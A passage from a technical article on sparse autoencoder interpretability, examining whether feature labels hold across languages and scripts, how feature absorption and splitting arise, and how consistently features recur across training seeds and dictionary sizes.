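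Both precision and recall can be worse on new text than on the original passages. Poor recall is easier to overlook, because a list of activating examples never includes text on which the feature is zero.

### What "Hebrew text" could mean

"Hebrew" can refer to a language, a script or the bytes that encode the script. Ordinary Hebrew text contains all three, so it can't show which one a feature responds to. Less common kinds of text can separate them:

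| New text | If the feature stands for the language | If it stands for the script | If it stands for the byte `\xd7` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yiddish in Hebrew letters | Zero | Active | Active |
| Hebrew in Latin letters, such as "shalom" | Active | Zero | Zero |
| Hebrew vowel marks, most of which begin with `\xd6` | Active | Active | Zero |

The last column fits the companion feature A/1/1016, which covers the byte `\xd7`. The main Hebrew feature, A/1/416, seems most likely to respond to the script. Its correlation of 0.55 with the Hebrew rule can't distinguish the script from the language, because the rule accepts any Hebrew letter and so counts Yiddish as Hebrew.

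The feature's effect on the output is a better clue. It makes Hebrew letters more likely to come next, which would improve predictions in Yiddish but harm them after romanised Hebrew (Hebrew in Latin letters) such as "shalom", where more Latin letters usually follow. Training is therefore unlikely to have made the feature respond to romanised Hebrew. The Arabic feature also responds to Farsi and Urdu, which use versions of the Arabic script, and this suggests that the Hebrew feature follows the script too. This is only an inference about the Hebrew feature. Running the model on a page of Yiddish and a page of romanised Hebrew would test it directly.

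### The same sentences in two scripts

Serbian makes it unusually easy to separate script from meaning, because its speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without losing anything. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used this to test whether features and their labels carry over to other languages and scripts.

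Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, and made a copy of the Serbian in Latin script. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded each English sentence and translated the new wording into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers then corrected any rewordings that sounded unnatural or changed the meaning. They accepted 96% of the English rewordings without changes, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length in the same language and script.

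The main experiments used Gemma-3-27B and SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 with 16,384 features. These SAEs were very sparse, with about 10 to 20 features active at a time. For each text, Karne recorded which features were active at the last token, then measured the overlap between pairs of texts:

```
overlap = features active on both texts / features active on at least one of them
```

If two texts each activate 15 features and have eight in common, the overlap is 8/22, or 0.36. Averaged over all layers, the results were:

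| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and reworded English | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and reworded Russian | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | English and unrelated Russian | 0.13 |

An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation share almost nothing but their meaning, yet their features overlap three times as much as those of unrelated sentences, reaching 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Many features therefore seem to respond to meaning across languages. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts had almost no relation to how differently the tokenizer split them, so tokenization probably doesn't explain the remaining difference.

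#### Where the labels failed

Karne then tested individual labels. A feature qualified for a given sentence if it was active on both the English original and the reworded Russian, and if another language model judged that its Neuronpedia label described content. "Olympic athletes" would pass this check, but a label about Cyrillic letters would not. If the label describes what the feature responds to, the feature should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases in which it wasn't:

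| Layer (of 62) | Reworded English | Original Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

In layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian versions is 30.1%, about twice the rate for Russian and about four times the rate for reworded English. The gap between Serbian and reworded English in this layer is the largest in the study. In layer 16, the Serbian rate is only 1.4 times the rate for reworded English.

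One feature that failed is labelled "Olympic athletes". For a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, it was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin-script versions but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one. Another, "diseases and conditions", failed on a Latin-script version instead. In a manual check of some failed features, the labels mostly fitted the features' strongest examples, so an ordinary inspection would not have revealed the problem.

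Better labelling probably wouldn't have helped much. Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same results, and so did the full set of features, including those whose labels described surface form. The results therefore reflect the features more than the quality of the labels. A label like "Olympic athletes" is misleading because it implies that the feature covers languages nobody checked.

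#### How large the gap really is

Karne warns that the gaps between languages are upper bounds, because English and Russian determined which features entered the test. Choosing features this way can create a gap even when equally many features respond in each language. Suppose 80 features respond to a topic in all three languages, 20 only in English and Russian, and 20 only in Serbian. Choosing the features that are active in English and Russian gives 100, of which 20 do not respond in Serbian. Choosing those that are active in Serbian also gives 100, but then the 20 that fail to respond do so in English.

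The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither script was used to choose the features. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio in layer 53 runs from 1.23 to 1.48, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. There is no clear difference in layer 16.

Karne looked only at the last token, so a feature for athletes could be active on the word "skier" and still count as a miss if it was zero at the end of the sentence. A small drop in strength also counts as a miss if it takes the feature below its threshold. A more general feature may have been active instead, in which case the model could still represent the content, but Karne did not examine which features replaced the missing ones.

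The order of the miss rates matches how common each kind of text probably is in the training data. English is the main language of roughly 40–45% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Russian accounts for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. About 70% of Serbian usage was in Latin script and 30% in Cyrillic, according to a 2016 estimate. How common the text is in training could plausibly explain the miss rates, but the study compared only three languages and did not vary the training data. The label failures also appeared in Gemma models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, but Karne did not test models outside the Gemma family.

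### Why romanisation seems to change so much more

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports lower overlap between scripts than the Serbian comparison. The study converted text in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Chinese to Latin letters and compared the features associated with each version. The overlap was typically below 0.3. Overlap between the romanised text and English was close to zero, so the model was not simply processing the romanised text as English.

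The two studies measured different features. Karne included every feature active at the last token, while Verma and colleagues kept only those that were strongly associated with particular languages. They worked out how often each feature was active in each language, scaled these rates so that they added up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

```
entropy = − sum over languages of p × ln(p)
```

Here p is a language's scaled rate. A feature active only in Hindi has an entropy of 0, while one equally active in 11 languages has an entropy of ln 11, about 2.4. The team kept low-entropy features that were active in at least 98% of some language's examples and on at least 10% of its tokens. A feature for athletes would be very unlikely to qualify, because most sentences in any language aren't about athletes.

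Both results could therefore be true of the same model. In a hypothetical example, a sentence written in two scripts activates the same 13 content features in both versions, plus two features in each version that respond only to its script. The overlap is 13/17, or 0.76, across all the active features, but 0 across the script features alone.

Other differences between the studies may contribute to the disagreement. Both Serbian scripts are in everyday use, while machine-romanised text is rare and may be unlike most of the model's training data. Verma and colleagues also used smaller models, and their SAEs were trained on MLP layers, while Karne's were trained on the residual stream. Applying the entropy filter to the two Serbian scripts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of features.

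The overlap stayed low even in the larger models that Verma and colleagues tested, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, although these could translate romanised text fairly well. Poor handling of romanised text is therefore probably not the main cause.

Verma and colleagues' result is more relevant to a label like "Hebrew text", because a feature that is active throughout Hebrew text resembles the ones they selected. They did not test Hebrew or Yiddish, but they did shuffle the words within each sentence, which destroys the grammar and preserves the script. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai, Korean and Japanese, the overlap between the features for normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7. These features evidently depend much more on characters and words than on sentence structure.

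The difference between scripts may also grow towards the output. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell native from romanised text using a model's internal values. Their accuracy rose from near chance to nearly perfect in the later layers. This fits the growing gap between Cyrillic and Latin in Karne's results, and it makes sense because the model must eventually choose a script for its next token.

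### Why a feature can stay at zero

A feature can also fail on ordinary text. One cause is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. It can keep a mathematics feature at zero on algebra.

The L1 penalty can produce this, for much the same reason that it can merge "the" with physics. Suppose that mathematical text of every kind adds 1 in one direction, and that algebra adds another 1 at a right angle to it. Ordinary mathematics is then (1, 0) and algebra is (1, 1). The SAE can represent algebra in two ways:

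| Features active on algebra | L1 cost |
|---|---|
| "Mathematics" at 1 and "what is special to algebra" at 1 | 2 |
| "Algebra" alone, pointing halfway between the two | 1.41 |

Both rebuild the values exactly, so training favours the second. For the second to work, the encoder must switch off the mathematics feature on algebra. A row of (1, −1) does this, since it gives 1 on ordinary mathematics and 1 − 1 = 0 on algebra.

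Every example that activates the broad feature is still about mathematics, so a reader or a language model would label the feature "mathematics" and couldn't tell from the examples that algebra is missing. The algebra feature's direction includes the mathematical part, so the information is still there, but anyone who used the broad feature alone to find mathematical text would miss every passage on algebra.

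#### Testing with newly written text

The imitation test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* can detect such gaps but not identify their cause. In Gemma-2-2B SAEs with about 65,000 features, features responded to 92–94% of the imitations on average, depending on how sparse the SAE was. In SAEs with about a million features, they responded to 85–87%, so failures were about twice as common. The same decline appeared in smaller experiments on seven SAE designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, which researchers developed partly to reduce problems of this kind.

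SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once did better on this test. Absorption would predict this, since these SAEs are under less pressure to reduce the number of active features by switching off the broad one. It may also partly explain Karne's misses, because those SAEs were so sparse.

The researchers also tried adding automatic labels to the examples in the instructions for writing the new texts. The resulting texts were less likely to activate the feature, so the examples alone apparently gave a better idea of what it responds to. After reading samples, the researchers concluded that the labels were sometimes too general or imprecise.

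However, imitations stay close to the original examples. Ten imitations of Hebrew passages would probably all use Hebrew letters, so a feature could score 100% even if its label doesn't hold for romanised Hebrew. To test that, someone has to think of a case that the examples don't contain.

### Looking for counterexamples

A more demanding approach is to search for text that proves a label wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* did this for supposed reasoning features in several models besides Gemma-2-2B. Its main experiments used Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and a version of Llama 8B trained for reasoning. In each setting, the researchers selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text.

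Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few of a feature's strongest words into other text raised the activation of 45–90% of the features. This test is generous because the range includes small effects and the researchers counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, 23 to 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect, meaning their average activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

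The researchers then took 248 features that had not responded clearly to the inserted words and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples:

1. Gemini read the feature's strongest tokens and passages and guessed what pattern it responded to.
2. It wrote text that had this pattern but no reasoning. A counterexample counted if the feature reached more than half of its highest activation on the original passages.
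3. It reworded passages of real reasoning without changing their meaning. Here a counterexample counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.
4. It repeated the process for up to ten rounds, or until it had three counterexamples of each kind.

Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, and it was highly confident about 236 of them. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". These features were also active on other text with the same phrasing, but not on reasoning without it.

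This is strong evidence against the label "reasoning" for these features, but it doesn't show how often the label would be wrong in ordinary text, because the procedure searches for failures and stops after finding a few. Running the procedure on a feature with a well-supported label, such as DNA, would help show how strict it is. Reasoning could also be spread over many features, which a test of single features would not detect.

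#### Why a label can end up describing a cue

The same researchers suggest that sparse training favours simple cues. Passages of reasoning may share a word such as "wait" but differ in many other ways. Suppose the shared cue adds 1 in one direction, while the rest of the reasoning has a typical total length of 1, spread over 100 other directions at right angles. Its typical size in each of those directions is only 0.1.

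If the SAE has one feature for each direction, minimizing the squared error plus λ times the L1 penalty lowers each activation by λ/2, or to zero if it is smaller than that. With λ = 0.4, the cue falls from 1 to 0.8. Most of the other 100 values are below 0.2, so they become zero. The researchers' formula implies that at most about 5% of the sum of those 100 values' squares is expected to remain.

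The cue therefore looks like the best "reasoning feature", even though the model may represent much more than the cue. The calculation assumes fixed directions, while a real SAE learns its own, so the researchers use it only to motivate their tests.

#### Making counterexamples part of labelling

Counterexamples can also improve a label before anyone relies on it. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that closely resemble a feature's activating text but do not activate it. A label that is too broad will wrongly cover these sentences. They also divide each label into components and revise it in several steps, and they report that this improves its quality. Karne similarly suggests drawing the activating examples from several languages and flagging features that respond differently to equivalent text.

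A researcher could start testing the label on Anthropic's "legal language" feature by adding phrases such as "pursuant to" and "hereinafter" to a recipe, and by rewriting a contract in plain English without changing its terms. If the feature is active on the recipe but inactive on the rewritten contract, "formal legal phrases" is a better label.

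## Would another training run find the same features?

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. With a different seed, feature 2937 would almost certainly have nothing to do with DNA. If another feature in the new dictionary responds to DNA, the label describes something that recurs; otherwise, it may only describe one run. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Position* that when features don't recur, people have to find and label features again for every new SAE.

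### Two models with different seeds

Bricken and colleagues compared run A/1 with run B/1, a dictionary of the same size for their second language model, which had a different seed. A model's neurons come in no particular order, so a direction in one model can't be compared with a direction in the other. The team therefore ran both models on the same text and looked for the B/1 feature whose activations correlated most with each A/1 feature's:

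| In the first model | Correlation with the closest match in the second |
|---|---|
| DNA feature | 0.92 |
| Hebrew feature | 0.92 |
| Arabic feature | 0.91 |
| Base64 feature | 0.85 |
| Median feature | 0.72 |
| Median neuron | 0.46 |

If two features are either on or off, rare, and active equally often, their correlation under Crall's formula equals the share of one feature's active tokens on which the other is also active. A correlation of 0.92 then means that they disagree on 8% of those tokens, and 0.72 means that they disagree on 28%.

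Half of the features had a match no better than 0.72, so the four well-known examples are unusually stable. The team chose them because they were easy to analyse, and a context that is easy to recognise is probably also easy for a second model to learn. A poor match could mean that the two language models learned different things, or that they learned the same thing and the two SAEs split it into features differently. This comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because both the language model and the SAE changed.

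Matching features also seem to have similar effects on the model's predictions, although their logit weights can be poorly correlated. The two Arabic features' logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. Both features promote Arabic letters, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens look like unrelated noise. The features for PLOS journal abbreviations have an activation correlation of 0.98 and a negative logit-weight correlation, even though both strongly promote only the full stop. When Bricken and colleagues counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, features with similar activations usually had similar effects.

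### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda gives more detail about his 2023 replication in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. His language model had one layer of 2,048 neurons and used GELU, a smoother function similar to ReLU. Its training text was 80% web pages and 20% Python code. The SAE had 16,384 features and recovered 92% of the loss, by the same generous measure that gave 79% for A/1.

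Of the first eight features Nanda examined outside the cluster of very rare ones, six seemed interpretable. One responds to headlines in title case. Another responds to phrases such as "and I" and makes the model more likely to predict "'ll" next. He did not measure how many of his features matched Anthropic's.

The rare features had encoder weights so similar that one input activated 95% of them at once. When Nanda trained another SAE with a new seed, a similar cluster appeared with almost the same encoder direction. The two clusters' averages had a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. He took this as a sign that the direction reflected something true about the language model.

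Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a preliminary research note, offers a less interesting explanation. The rare features have almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such neuron is always close to 0.01 and the SAE subtracts an offset of 0.11 from it, so the encoder receives about −0.1 at every token. A weight of 5 on this neuron then always adds −0.5, which is equivalent to lowering the feature's own offset by 0.5.

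A feature that has not learned a useful direction only adds to the error and the L1 penalty when it activates, so training keeps pushing its activation down. It can do this by increasing the weights on those neurons. Training pushes every such feature in the same way, which explains why their encoder weights agree, even across seeds. The cluster therefore probably consists of features that the L1 penalty suppressed before they became useful.

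Finding the same feature in another training run is weaker evidence than it seems, because SAE training can produce the same artefact every time. Lamsiyah and colleagues also caution that recurrence alone does not confirm what a feature means.

### Feature splitting

Dictionary size also changes which features appear. The smallest dictionary, A/0, has three features for technical writing. Larger dictionaries replace them with narrower features, such as those for "the" in machine learning, algebra and field theory. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

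To trace it, they took pairs of features from different dictionaries and computed the cosine similarity of their activations twice, first over the tokens where one feature is active and then over the tokens where the other is. They kept the higher value. Suppose a broad feature is active on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one on 100 of them, always at the same strength. Their cosine similarity is 0.32 over all the text, but 1 over the narrow feature's 100 tokens. The team drew a link between two features when the higher value exceeded about 0.4.

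Some features split as the dictionary grows, while others merge. A narrow feature can therefore link to several broader ones, so the links do not form a simple tree. The larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", which precede slightly different nouns.

Whether a label is correct therefore depends on which dictionary the feature comes from. "The in mathematics" can be right for a feature in A/0, and "the in machine learning" can be right for one in A/2. Both dictionaries describe the same 512 neurons at different levels of detail. A label moved to a larger dictionary will probably be too broad.

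Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which a dictionary of unlimited size would find. If so, a smaller dictionary would summarize groups of similar features, and choosing exactly the right size would matter less. But they also considered that the model might represent some things as continuous ranges, which a dictionary could keep dividing more finely. In that case, there would be no correct number of features to find.

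### What larger dictionaries add

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough dictionary would give a canonical set of units. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of the units breaks down into smaller ones. They used two Gemma SAEs and eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features.

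One way to compare two dictionaries is to add features from the larger one to the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the added feature carries information the smaller dictionary missed. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which is now counted twice. For the GPT-2 dictionaries, a threshold of 0.7 on the cosine similarity with the closest feature in the smaller dictionary separated the two cases fairly well.

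The SAE with 1,536 features has one for "make sure" that has no close counterpart among the 768 features of the smallest SAE. When that feature is active, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger one. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart. The other 879 did, and some of them must share one because the smallest SAE has only 768 features. The larger SAE therefore contains new information and also divides some of the smaller SAE's features more finely.

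Larger dictionaries can also combine features. A small dictionary could represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which would be active on a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours this because fewer features are active, which is also why it can merge "the" with physics.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from an average of about four parts, drawn from a set of 2,304. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words beginning with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

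This is good evidence that many features are not atomic. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so the Einstein feature may well contain something that its parts don't capture. The study also left out very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, and they recommend choosing the size that works best for the task.

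### The same model and data with a new seed

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, with only their random starting weights differing.

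Both SAEs took the same neurons as input, so their directions could be compared without any conversion. An algorithm paired the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two training runs with different seeds shared only 42% of their features. Across nine seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, two runs shared 30%. Overlap was lower with larger dictionaries and higher with longer training.

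Features found in more runs had higher label scores on average, but some that didn't recur also scored well. In one run, a feature labelled as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.87 on detection. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows why failing to find a feature for legal citations in one dictionary is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent legal citations.

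Agreement between published SAEs can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. This shared seed may have helped another study match features between neighbouring layers.

They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's internal values, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

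### Whether consistency is achievable

Song and colleagues reply that inconsistency depends on how researchers design and train SAEs, and that the field should routinely measure it. Their measure pairs the features of two dictionaries in much the same way and averages the similarities:

```
consistency = average of |cosine similarity| over all matched pairs
```

TopK SAEs reached a consistency score of about 0.80 on real language-model activations. When two dictionaries were more consistent, the labels of their matched features tended to be closer in meaning.

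Many features can fail to recur even when the average similarity is 0.80. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other 40% had 0.575, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass the 0.7 threshold. The disagreement between the two papers is more about what researchers should expect from SAEs than about the measurements.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Suppose every input is a sum of at most k directions, and no two different sums of this kind give the same values. If two SAEs reconstruct enough such inputs perfectly, they must have learned the same directions. The number of inputs in the theorem is:

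```
n = k × C(d, k)²
```

Here d is the dictionary size and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from it. With 16 features and three active at a time, n is 940,800. Song and colleagues' artificial test of this size used only 50,000 inputs, yet the TopK SAE's directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. The theorem may therefore require more data than necessary. With 16,384 features and 64 active, n exceeds 10³⁶⁰, so the theorem can't guarantee anything about an SAE of ordinary size.

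The ranking of the two designs also reverses on real models. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across training runs than TopK SAEs did. One likely reason is that the artificial test gave the TopK SAE the correct dictionary size and k, which nobody knows for a real model.

### Which features recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual feature comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then repeated the measurement for other designs, all with 16,384 features:

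| SAE design | Active features per token | Variation reproduced | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The 2023 dictionaries used ReLU and an L1 penalty, the most stable design in this comparison. That is reassuring about the older features, although this design also captures less of the layer's activity. More training made TopK SAEs more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of their features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

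Removing a set of stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for unstable features mentioned a substring 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Stable features were more often about phrases, grammatical roles or broader groups of meanings.

Recurrence also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which label scores had failed to do. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, even though their labels could still score well. The features in Nanda's cluster would probably not count as stable either, because they shared their encoder weights but their decoder directions, which Gerasimov and colleagues compare, looked random.

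#### Different directions in the same space

A feature that fails to reappear isn't necessarily noise. Suppose three features in one run point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and in another run the SAE learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but all three features would count as missing because no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other.

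Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than stable ones, and the main dimensions they occupied in one run also accounted well for the unstable features in other runs. In an artificial test, the researchers confined 20 of 100 true features to a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while features in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

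This supports a position between the two sides of the dispute. Many features recur across training runs reliably enough to be treated as properties of the model. Elsewhere, the same space recurs but the directions within it depend on the seed, so a direction labelled in one run may have no counterpart in another. The team does not claim that this explains every unstable feature.

### Making features more consistent

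One remedy is to choose features for their stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary reproduced nearly as much variation as an ordinary SAE. Some features became less stable during that training, which suggests that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction. The method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

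*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the SAE's weights. Its measurements exclude features whose encoder and decoder directions have little in common. Such a rule can raise the percentage of shared features without making any feature more stable, so comparisons between methods need to use the same rule.

Jin and colleagues try to reduce splitting within a single dictionary. Suppose a concept appears with strength 1 in two passages. One feature could cover both passages, or two features could cover one each. The L1 penalty is 2 either way. Their method, C²R, takes the square root of the sum of each feature's squared activations across a batch of passages, then adds the results over all features. This gives a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, for the single feature and 1 + 1 = 2 for the two separate features, so training now favours the single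 feature.

C²R applies this penalty only to each feature and its nearest neighbour, and weights it by how similar their directions are, to avoid merging unrelated concepts. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. C²R encourages an SAE to use the same feature for a concept in every passage, but it does not directly require SAEs trained with different seeds to learn the same feature.
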